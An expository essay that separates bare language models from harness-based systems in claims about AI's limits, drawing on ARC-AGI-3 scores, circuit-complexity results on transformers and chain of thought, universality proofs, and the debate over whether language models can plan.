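# Bare models and whole systems in claims about the limits of AI

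## What "the model" and "the system" mean

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next. People seldom use one by itself. Chat products, coding assistants and most research tests place the network inside other software, which supplies its instructions, runs programs for it, stores its notes and stops it when the work is done. A limit claim, such as "language models cannot plan", states that some kind of AI cannot do some kind of task. Many limit claims don't specify whether they are about the network alone or the network together with this software, and a claim can be true of the network but false of the whole.

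A dispute from September 2026 depends on this ambiguity. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of reasoning, runs a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to work out unfamiliar games by playing them. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same OpenAI model. With the foundation's Standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000.

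These figures can be interpreted in two ways. One is that the model can solve the games, because the added software only kept the model's own earlier reasoning available. The other is that the software deserves the credit, because more than a third of the score was lost when the software changed. The Next Web took the second view in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI argued for the first view about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because ARC Prize's software discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, and without its past reasoning the model had to interpret the game afresh at every turn.

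The two readers agree on every number. Neither number is a score for the network alone, because the Standard software also carries notes from step to step.

### The units, from smallest to largest

The smallest unit a claim about AI's limits can cover is a forward pass, one run of the input through the network's layers. Each pass produces the next token, a word or piece of a word. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of computation in each pass, and formal proofs about what such networks cannot compute start from this fact.

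To write a sentence, a small program picks a token from the probabilities produced by a pass through the network, adds it to the input and runs the network again. The bare model is the trained network, with fixed weights, run in this decoding loop without tools, outside memory or a checker. It can write out intermediate steps before it answers. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it matters because later passes can use it as input.

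Bare models are rarer in experiments than the phrase "no tools" suggests. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test made of 23,777 human-written puzzles, switched tool use off but still reached the models through agent software. In the latest runs, that software put a system prompt of roughly 7,500 characters, which the researchers could not control, in front of every puzzle.

A somewhat larger unit is the same bare model run several times on one problem, with some way to choose among the answers. This can be a majority vote or a verifier, meaning a program, model or person that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. An oracle verifier is always right, often because it has the answer key. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − A)^K, where A is the chance for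 a single attempt. With A at 10% and K at 32, this comes to about 97%. But this is only the chance that a correct answer is among the attempts. The method of choosing has to count as part of the unit because the correct answer must still be picked out.

A tool is a program that the model can request in its output, such as a calculator, a web search or a command line. A memory store holds notes, files or saved reasoning outside the weights for the model to read later. Both need a harness, which is the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, keeps its records and decides when to stop. A system is a model together with its harness, tools, memory store and any checkers. According to *AlphaDiana* (2026), once a model acts in a loop and keeps state between steps, the object being evaluated is the full system.

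"Harness" has no settled definition, as Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. Some writers use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for what executes the run. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction because the harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents during the run. They exclude from the harness the model's weights, its training data and whatever the agent works on, such as a codebase. They concede that the border between model and harness is not always sharp, since developers train models in later stages with particular harnesses.

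A harness can run many instances of one model at once, or several different models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) allows for a set of models with different strengths, costs and context limits. The harness must then also choose which model acts at each step. One instance might plan, another write code and a third review it. If the group completes a task that each instance fails on its own, no single run of a network has done the task.

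The largest unit includes people. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, a research agent searches and reads freely but needs its user's approval to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form. Clicking "allow" adds little beyond permission, but a user who rejects two bad drafts and hints at what is wrong with them acts as a verifier and is partly responsible for the success.

Putting a model inside a larger system does not guarantee a better result. On *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test with long inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60.0% when it answered directly and from 40.5% to 68.0% inside four harnesses.

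### What stays fixed during a task

Training sets the weights, the numbers inside the network, and ordinary use doesn't change them. When a system seems to get better at a job over an afternoon, the network's input has changed. Guo and colleagues describe the same frozen model adapting to instructions, examples, retrieved documents and its own intermediate outputs.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the model the conversation so far with each request, because it does not rely on the server to remember earlier requests. When this history approaches the context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can handle, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary so that the model can continue. This step is called compaction. The model loses any detail that the summary omits, unless the detail is also in a file that the model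 can open.

Memory across sessions is similar. *HoMe* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI assistants, uses the symbol m_t for the state of the files and indexes after session t. The system rewrites these over successive sessions, while the language model stays fixed. "The assistant remembers my name" and "the weights have not changed since training" can therefore both be true.

### One turn around the loop

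Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, define an agent as a model M running inside a harness H, written Agent = H[M]. They divide the harness into six functions: observe, build context, control, act, update and govern. The environment and the criteria for success are outside both the model and the harness.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a login page. The harness *observes* by turning raw signals, here the state of the project and later the output of programs, into text that the model can use. It then *builds the context*. According to Bolin, the context in Codex contains general instructions, definitions of the tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the current folder and the developer's message. The model reads this and writes a proposal, such as a request to run the project's tests. Nothing has happened to the project yet. The harness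 *governs* by checking the proposal against permissions and budgets, and *acts* by running the command. One test fails on an empty password, and the harness *updates* its records with the command and its output. *Control* then determines whether to call the model again, retry, delegate or stop.

With the failure in its context, the model can issue tool calls to open the relevant file, edit it and rerun the tests. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a typical run in which the agent reads several files, runs the tests, edits the code, reruns the tests, fixes a style error and tests again. ByteByteGo attributes the decision to stop to the harness. Bolin explains more precisely that the loop ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. The harness therefore ends the loop in response to the model's output.

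Zhang and colleagues write the model's output y as a draw from M(· | c), where c is the context that the harness has built. The model receives information about the bug only through c and can respond only with y, which is a proposed action. In *Puzzling-Bench*, models sometimes wrote tool calls even with tools switched off, but these were plain text that no software executed.

Zhang and colleagues count repeated generations, subagents and persistent memory as instances of the same formula, so it fits most of the units above. A bare model is the case where H does almost nothing. The formula does not settle whether the model or the whole system fixed the bug. The model chose the line to change, and it might have chosen the same line if the developer had pasted the file into a chat window, or guessed wrong without the test output. Finding out would require running the model without the harness.

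### Four blanks in a limit claim

A claim about the limits of AI can be tested once it specifies the model or system, the task, the resources allowed and the level of success required. People tend to leave out the resources. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3, an older OpenAI model, scored 82.8% on a public set of puzzles with six samples per task and 91.5% with 1,024. The second score took roughly 172 times as much computation.

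"AI cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers" specifies only the task. The claim looks sound if "AI" means a network that must give the product at once, without a reasoning trace. The product has up to twenty digits, so giving it usually takes several forward passes, but none of them produces written working. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models got more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right under this condition, but frontier models could not do five-digit ones.

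Even so, "cannot" may describe the training more than the unit. Researchers featured in the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* trained small networks of two to twelve layers in the standard way, and all of them got under 1% on four-digit multiplication. After one addition, the two-layer network reached 99% without training on written-out steps, as a companion article reports, the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*

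Models can handle longer numbers when they are allowed a reasoning trace. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng, interviewed in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), found that OpenAI's o1 struggled with numbers beyond nine digits, while the earlier GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check with later updates, found no model in May 2025 that could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved that problem and six easier ones correctly on all five tries.

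The check has weaknesses. The 2025 answer key gave a rounded product, so a correct answer could have been marked wrong, and the digits are so orderly that the product might have appeared in a model's training text. Nine also falls short of ten. Still, a flat "cannot" is hard to defend for the best bare models of 2026 if they are allowed to write out their working.

Meeting that proviso can take many tokens. Reasoning models in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, so a limit of a few hundred tokens might well make the claim true again.

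Whether a model can do a task also depends on how often it must succeed. Liu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model six-digit multiplications in base 7. It got 14% right on the first attempt, but over 32 attempts it found the right answer at least once for 84% of the problems, so it can do the task, though not reliably. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family found no right answers at seven digits or more, which suggests that it cannot do those problems at all, although 32 attempts are not enough to prove it.

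The claim no longer holds when the model has a calculator, because the program's product is exact and the model only has to call the tool and copy the digits correctly. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) recommends tools for this reason where reliability matters most. Errors can still arise in how the model interacts with tools. For example, sanand0 found that DeepSeek V3, which had no tool available, invented one to double-check its results.

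### Two errors of mismatch

A sceptic may say that the network cannot multiply ten-digit numbers without written working, and a critic may reply that a chat assistant multiplies such numbers every day by running a line of code. The reply does not refute the claim, because the claim is about the model alone and the reply is about the larger system, which can also run code. The reply may still be worth making, since most users care about the answer and not about where the arithmetic took place.

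Sceptics make their own mistake when they narrow a claim after AI succeeds and treat it as the claim they started with. Someone says that AI cannot do certain sums, sees a system do one, and objects that the calculator did it. If a bare model then works through the sum in writing, the same person objects that the scratch paper did it and that the network still cannot do it in one go. Each objection may be true of the smaller unit, but the original claim was not limited to that unit, and most listeners would have applied it to the product in front of them. The sceptic should concede that the broad claim was wrong and present the narrow one as a new claim.

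A useful test is whether the result would have counted if it had gone the other way. Anyone who cites a coding agent's failure as proof that models cannot reason is judging the whole system, and has to accept the system's successes as evidence too. Likewise, critics of the sceptics cannot blame every failure on a poor harness and credit every success to the model.

The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the claim that no AI system could master those games. The relevant figure for claims about GPT-6 Astra with only the notes it chose to keep is 62.7%. ARC Prize's two runs provide no figure for the bare model. According to The Next Web, ARC Prize does not claim that the result amounts to artificial general intelligence. Such a claim would cover a far wider range of tasks.

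## One forward pass and a written chain of reasoning

Most formal proofs about what language models cannot compute concern the smallest unit, a single forward pass. They cover the transformer, the network design behind essentially all large language models in use today. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these proofs as they stood in August 2026.

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it, and a small network then processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a longer input adds parallel work but no layers. A step that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer, so the longest possible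 chain of dependent steps is the same for a prompt of a hundred tokens as for one of a hundred thousand.

Theorists model a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, meaning that the depth is the same for every input length n. The number of gates may grow polynomially with n, for instance as n², and each gate may read any number of bits. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

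Theorists show that a pass stays within TC0 by building a small circuit for each operation in a layer, joining these circuits and stacking the layers. The number of layers is constant, so the depth of the whole circuit is too. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages over up to n positions.

The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with roughly log n bits, or about 20 bits for an input of a million tokens. Most theorists reject unlimited precision as unrealistic, because a single number could then hold any amount of information. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that with fixed precision, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long enough input gives each position a weight that rounds down to zero. A pass with fixed precision is weaker than one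 with log n bits and stays within AC0, the same class without majority gates.

### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row, labelled A to E from left to right. Someone makes n swaps, each between two cups, and the task is to give the final order. For example, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 5 changes the row from ABCDE to BACDE, then to BECDA, then to AECDB.

Anyone who works through the swaps one at a time only has to remember the current order. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries is enough to look up the next order. This procedure is an example of a finite automaton, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The regular languages are the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise.

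A single pass cannot work through the swaps one by one when there are many more swaps than layers. Some tasks have a shortcut. If someone keeps turning a coin over, counting the turns is enough to know which side is up, because their order doesn't matter. But the order of the swaps matters. If the second swap above came first, the row after two swaps would be EACDB instead of BECDA.

A network can still take a partial shortcut. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at the same time, and then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds, and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

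NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of n and each gate reads at most two inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list the simulation of automata as NC1-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class. David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of just five objects is already this hard. If a single pass could track the cups through any number of swaps, every problem in NC1 would also be in TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so this limit on a single pass is conditional.

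The task becomes easy once the model can write down the order after each swap. To produce the line AECDB, it needs only the line BECDA and the instruction to swap positions 1 and 5, so no pass has to handle more than one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the same for every finite automaton. After reading the input, their transformer writes one state of the automaton per step. At each step, attention retrieves the next input symbol, and the small network in the layer works out the next state from that symbol and the state just written, which is the newest token in the transformer's input. The hard part is finding the right symbol among n, so they devised a way to test whether two positions match by comparing normalised vectors. An input of n symbols takes n + 1 written steps, and the last one shows whether the automaton accepts the input.

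### What a given amount of writing buys

Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the class of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps on inputs of length n. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only as log n, and P is the class it can solve in a number of steps that is polynomial in n. The following table gives the main results.

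| Written steps | What transformers can recognise | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | About log n bits of precision |
| About log n | Only problems in L (Merrill and Sabharwal); only problems in TC0 (Kolaitis and Sengupta) | About log n bits; softmax attention for the tighter bound |
| About n | All regular languages, and some problems beyond them | About log n bits, saturated attention, projected pre-norm |
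| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | The same, plus strict causal masking |

The assumptions in the last two rows differ slightly from the design of real models. Softmax attention, the usual kind, gives every visible position some weight, whereas saturated attention divides the weight equally among only the highest-scoring positions. Projected pre-norm lets a layer normalise a selected part of its input instead of all of it, and strict causal masking stops a position from attending to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal need these features to prove what transformers can do, but not to prove what they cannot do. The limits are therefore better supported for real models than the abilities are, although Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax attention can imitate most of the idealised kinds.

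A logarithmic number of steps is very few, about 20 for an input of a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which it helps. Of the two bounds in that row, only TC0 rules out tracking the cups, again assuming that TC0 differs from NC1. The bound of L does not, because a computer with logarithmic memory can track them by storing just the current order and its place in the list.

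When a transformer writes more tokens, its reasoning trace can act as the memory of a general computer. The proof for P uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the machine moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, a later pass adds up all the moves so far to find that position, then looks for the most recent token that records a symbol written there.

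### From "a pass cannot" to "the model cannot"

A transformer provably cannot track five cups through a long series of swaps in one forward pass. A sceptic might conclude that language models cannot do it either, since they are transformers, but a bare model runs many passes and reads what it has written. Merrill and Sabharwal's results directly contradict the sceptic's conclusion, at least for their idealised transformer.

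A sceptic can correctly object that the network has no loop of its own and depends on the decoding program to feed its output back. But language models produce every sentence this way, so a claim that excludes the decoding loop is about a device that outputs one token and stops.

When a user or a piece of software demands an immediate answer, or allows only a few tokens of working, the limit on a single forward pass is close to being the limit on the model. Merrill and Sabharwal cite tests in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on reasoning problems modelled on these theorems. Such failures, which date from 2023, do not show whether the limit lies in a single pass or in the model as a whole unless the test also controls how much the model may write.

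Even for a single pass, the theorem concerns only exact answers for inputs of every length, and it does not give the number of swaps at which a particular network fails. If each round of pairing took two layers, a network with 20 layers could in principle follow a thousand swaps. The theorem also does not explain every failure. It is a standard result in circuit theory that multiplication of whole numbers is in TC0, so the trouble frontier models have multiplying five-digit numbers without written working must have another cause.

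### Longer traces solve more problems

Linear writing is enough for the cups and polynomial writing for everything in P, but this leaves open whether each increase in between makes a difference. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that even small increases do. For every ε > 0 and every well-behaved function r(n) that is at least n,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

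The symbol means that the second class contains everything in the first and more. For example, if r(n) = n and ε = 0.01, transformers can solve some problems with about n^1.01 written steps but not with any fixed multiple of n.

The proof starts from a much coarser gap. Merrill and Sabharwal's work implies that a Turing machine can simulate r written steps in at most about r³ steps of its own, and that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine at one token per step. The time hierarchy theorem, a classical result, guarantees that Turing machines with r⁹ steps solve some problems that are out of reach with r³. Putting these together gives

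CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r³) ⊊ TIME(r⁹) ⊆ CoT(r⁹),

where TIME stands for the problems a Turing machine can solve in that many steps. So r⁹ written steps are more powerful than r.

Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding the input with meaningless filler. Suppose that r^(1+ε) steps were no better than r. Take any problem that a transformer can solve in r^(1+2ε) steps and lengthen its inputs with asterisks. The number of steps stays the same, but relative to the longer input it is only r^(1+ε). By the supposition, some transformer can then solve the padded problem in r steps. Another transformer can take the original input, write the asterisks itself and solve the padded problem in at most r^(1+ε) steps, measured by the original length. So r^(1+2ε) steps are no better than r^(1+ε), and therefore no better than r. Each repetition of the argument doubles the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1.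 For ε = 0.01, ten repetitions would make more than r⁹ steps no better than r, which contradicts the coarse gap.

Most of the technical work in the paper deals with the padding, because an ordinary transformer would also attend to the asterisks, which would change the result. Le and colleagues use the same kind of idealised attention as Merrill and Sabharwal, and they leave open what happens when a model writes fewer than n steps. Their proof is by contradiction and does not identify a familiar task that needs the extra steps. Still, it means that a claim about the limits of a model with a reasoning trace has to specify how long the trace may be.

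### Two proofs that language models are universal computers

A universal computer can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic language model with a bounded input is not universal, because it is equivalent to a finite automaton. Strictly speaking, an ordinary laptop is also a finite automaton. The limit is less severe than it sounds because the automaton can be so large. With Schuurmans's example input length of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has more than 19,000 digits.

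Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, to a dictionary that stores values under names. A short Python program repeatedly fetches the current instruction from the dictionary, inserts the stored values that the instruction refers to and sends the text to the model. It then uses pattern matching to find assignments in the reply, such as a new value for a variable, and updates the dictionary. The instructions simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. In one state the machine does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 cases instead of 30, and Schuurmans checked that the model gave the right output in all of them.

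Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle and reports that other models failed. He had to avoid if-then-else instructions because he could not get reliable answers to them.

In this system, the dictionary stores the tape, and the Python program moves along it by adding or subtracting 1. The model determines the next state, the symbol to write and the direction of the move, as a 30-entry table does in the original Turing machine. Schuurmans restricted the parser to finite-state operations so that the surrounding program would not make the system universal on its own. The proof establishes that the combination is universal, but a much simpler component could have taken the model's place.

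A year later, Schuurmans raised this kind of objection to his own result. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) write that the outside parsers weaken the 2023 result because they take over computational work from the model. Their paper sets out to prove that an "unaided" language model is computationally universal.

Their proof uses a Lag system, a type of computer that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. At each step, it looks up the first few symbols of a string in a list of rules, adds the result to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same 15-state Turing machine into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each of which reads two symbols. They put the rules into one system prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, switched off the randomness in the model's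 output and checked that it applied every rule correctly.

The construction is simple but extremely slow. On a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated machine one place to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and moving it one place to the right usually takes 980,400.

### Is the extended decoding an outside aid?

In ordinary decoding, each new token goes directly after the text the model just read. In the "extended" decoding of the 2024 proof, the model reads two symbols from the front of a long string, and its answer goes at the end of the string, which may be well outside the context window. The window then moves forward by one symbol. Software also has to put the system prompt before the next two symbols at every call.

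Schuurmans and colleagues have a reasonable defence of their loop. Every language model needs some loop to produce more than one token, and theirs is much simpler than the Python program of 2023, with no parser and no variables. A still simpler version, in which the model emits one symbol at a time, is identical to ordinary decoding whenever the input fits in the context window.

But the string is a memory without a size limit, and most of it lies outside the model's input at any moment. It is also hard to credit the model with universality, because a corollary in the 2024 paper shows that under extended decoding even a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine. A 4-gram model is just a table that picks the next symbol based on the previous three. Universality also depends on the details of the loop. Another corollary shows that if each answer may contain only one symbol, the string can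 never grow, and no such table is universal, whatever its size.

"Unaided" is therefore too strong. The 2024 proof is about a system with a very small harness, which stores the string, builds each input and stops when a halt symbol appears. The model itself, a trained network given a carefully written prompt, applied 2,027 arbitrary rules without a mistake, which is a more modest result but perhaps a more interesting one.

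### What can be expressed and what training finds

Even if transformers with enough written steps can solve every problem in P, a current model may not solve every such problem, however long it reasons. Enthusiasts can make the opposite error from the sceptic's by assuming that it will.

The theorems about ability show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. The theorems about limits do apply to trained models, because training cannot find weights that don't exist.

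To track the coin, a network has to determine whether the number of turns is odd or even, a problem theorists call PARITY. This problem is in TC0 because a shallow circuit can count. Yet Strobl and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, and they add that there are theoretical reasons to doubt that transformers can recognise it at all. Membership in TC0 therefore does not guarantee that a pass can express a solution or that training will find one. The University of Chicago's multiplication networks show more clearly that training can miss a solution the network can express, since two layers were enough for four-digit products but standard training did not find the weights.

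Schuurmans's proofs avoid part of this difficulty because they use models that companies had already trained. However, people designed the Turing machine, translated it into instructions and adjusted the prompts until the model followed them. Users usually want a model to find the right method for a new problem, which is a different task from carrying out a program someone else wrote.

Long traces also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it handles each swap correctly 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand swaps without an error. The theorems assume exact execution, and developers have to get close to that by training models to reason at length.

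The context window also limits how much reasoning a model can write out. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of its size. If a swap and the order written after it take ten tokens together, this is enough for 25,600 swaps. Other problems fill the window much faster. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links takes on the order of n² steps for an input of n tokens, so an input of about 500 tokens would fill the same window. They think a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is likely to be impractical. The amount of text a solution requires also matters in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which is part of the debate about planning.

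With a fixed window, the distinctions between these classes disappear, because a large enough table could list the answer to every possible input. Strobl and colleagues argue that unlimited lengths are still worth studying because windows keep growing and some of the predicted failures already appear on short strings. This seems right, provided that both sides apply the same standard to the theorems. A sceptic who cites the limits for unbounded n cannot dismiss the universality proofs on the grounds that real memory is finite, and an enthusiast who cites universality has to say where the memory will come from. Once a trace outgrows the window, something other than the network has to store the earlier steps and decide which of them to feed back to the model.

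## The claim that language models cannot plan

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is met at the end. For example, a truck delivering a package from Paris to London has to load it before leaving. Programs called classical planners search for such sequences, and other programs check step by step whether a finished plan is valid.

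The best-known sceptical claim comes from a group at Arizona State University. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". "Auto-regressive" refers to ordinary token-by-token decoding, and "by themselves" limits the claim to the bare model. The second half of the title describes a larger system, in which the model suggests ideas and other programs check them. Quoting only the first half to show that no AI system can plan misuses the paper.

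### The argument in premises

Kambhampati and colleagues do not present their argument as a list, but it amounts to the following:

1. A language model spends the same time on each token whether the question is easy or hard, so it cannot be reasoning its way to the answer.
2. Renaming the objects and actions in a planning task leaves the task itself unchanged, but it ruins the models' scores. The models are therefore probably recalling plans that resemble ones in their training text.
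3. Recall can supply knowledge about a domain, such as what each action requires. But a valid plan also has to fit the steps together so that none of them blocks another.
4. If a model works by recall, checking a plan is no easier for it than writing one, so its criticism of its own plans is unreliable.
5. A bare model therefore cannot plan, and only a checker outside the model can guarantee that a plan is valid.

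Kambhampati and colleagues support the premise about time with the example of asking a model whether a statement follows from a set of logical axioms. No procedure settles every question of this kind, but a model answers yes or no equally fast each time. They anticipate the objection that the model could write out its reasoning first, and reply that this changes the prompt. That reply is weak because a harder question can lead to a longer reasoning trace, and so to more forward passes. The premise holds for a single pass, but not for a bare model that is allowed to write at length.

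The premise about fitting steps together is more persuasive, and it explains why other researchers had reported that models could plan. A model asked for a wedding plan produces a sensible list, which looks like a plan because nobody tries to execute it line by line. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the tasks in other studies had parts that didn't interfere with each other, or a person kept prompting the model until the plan came out right. In the second case, the system that planned included the person as well as the model. They compare this case to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner.

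They support the premise about self-criticism with their group's experiments with GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. GPT-4 was bad at finding colourings and no better at judging them. When it criticised and revised its own answers, its results got worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

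This evidence is about particular models, and Kambhampati and colleagues leave room for exceptions. They accept that training on corrections might make a model's critiques more relevant, and that a model could in principle learn to verify plans if no guarantee is required. Researchers have since tried both approaches. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains models to recover from their mistakes. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has models criticise their own plans and describes some results on disguised tasks as "impressive".

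### Blocksworld and its disguise

The group's main evidence comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models. Its standard domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack). The hand holds one block at a time and can only take a block with nothing on top of it. The usual test has 600 problems with three to five blocks that take 2 to 16 actions to solve. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 and InstructGPT solved no problems with five blocks.

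Mystery Blocksworld is the same set of problems with misleading names for the objects and actions. The names do not affect a classical planner, which uses only the formal rules. The following table gives the results for prompts without a worked example. They come from Kambhampati and colleagues and from a later paper by the same group, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024).

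| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The first three rows are strong evidence for the sceptics. A model that solves more than half of the problems under familiar names but none under misleading ones is unlikely to have a general method for them. The last row is for OpenAI's first reasoning model, which appeared a few months after the 2024 paper.

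### How the LLM-Modulo loop works

Kambhampati and colleagues propose LLM-Modulo, a form of generate-and-test. Suppose a green block sits on a red one, and the goal is to have the red block on a blue one. Given this problem, the model writes a candidate plan that begins by picking up the red block. A translation step, which a language model can also perform, turns the plan into the formal notation the checkers need.

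Verifiers, which the paper calls critics, then examine the plan. Hard critics check correctness. For classical planning, a hard critic can be VAL, a program that checks each action in turn against the rules. VAL would reject this plan at the first action, because the green block is in the way. Soft critics, which may be language models themselves, judge qualities such as style or how well the plan fits the user's preferences.

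A controller gathers the criticisms into a new prompt, which may contain only "no, try again", one error, a list of all the errors or a suggested better sequence. The model proposes another plan, perhaps moving the green block first, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts. People help write the rules once per domain and specify the goal once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop itself so that no one accidentally supplies the solution.

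Any plan the loop produces satisfies the critics' rules, however poor the model is. But the loop may never produce a plan, because the model has to propose a valid one first. With VAL and up to 15 rounds of criticism, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a delivery domain. In Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

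In a travel-planning test, the best earlier prompting methods produced acceptable itineraries with GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.7% of the time. Ten rounds of criticism made models about six times as successful as they were without it, but a weak model's success rate was still low. Kambhampati and colleagues say that a classical planner needs far fewer resources than their loop for problems it can handle. They recommend the loop for problems that nobody can state precisely enough for a planner.

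### Reasoning models and a new category

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) appeared about a week after o1-preview. The title repeats the claim that large language models (LLMs) cannot plan and puts o1 in a new category, Large Reasoning Models (LRMs). OpenAI had also presented o1 as the start of a new series. Valmeekam and colleagues describe earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. They did not know how o1 worked, but guessed that OpenAI had trained it to produce and select reasoning traces, perhaps with some search before each answer.

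Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview harder tests. When random strings replaced the misleading names, it solved 37% of the problems. It solved 24% of a set of 110 problems that used ordinary names but had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. They made another 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, and o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible. For 54, it wrote a full plan, which could not work. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the standard test, taking about 0.12 seconds per problem, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview.

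The new category could be a way of protecting the old claim. To its credit, the group drew the distinction immediately and said plainly that o1 far surpassed earlier models. If o1 ran a hidden search program around its network, it was also a larger system than the claim covered. That defence does not work for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, which writes its reasoning token by token like any autoregressive model, with no search program around it. If R1 can plan, then an autoregressive language model can plan by itself, unless "language model" is defined to exclude any model trained to reason at length.

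*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested this with much harder problems and has since added newer models. It uses 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the formal rules, the task, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. VAL only scored the plans. The test was therefore of bare models with reasoning traces, as far as outsiders can tell with a commercial service. In the disguised versions of the tasks, random strings replaced every name.

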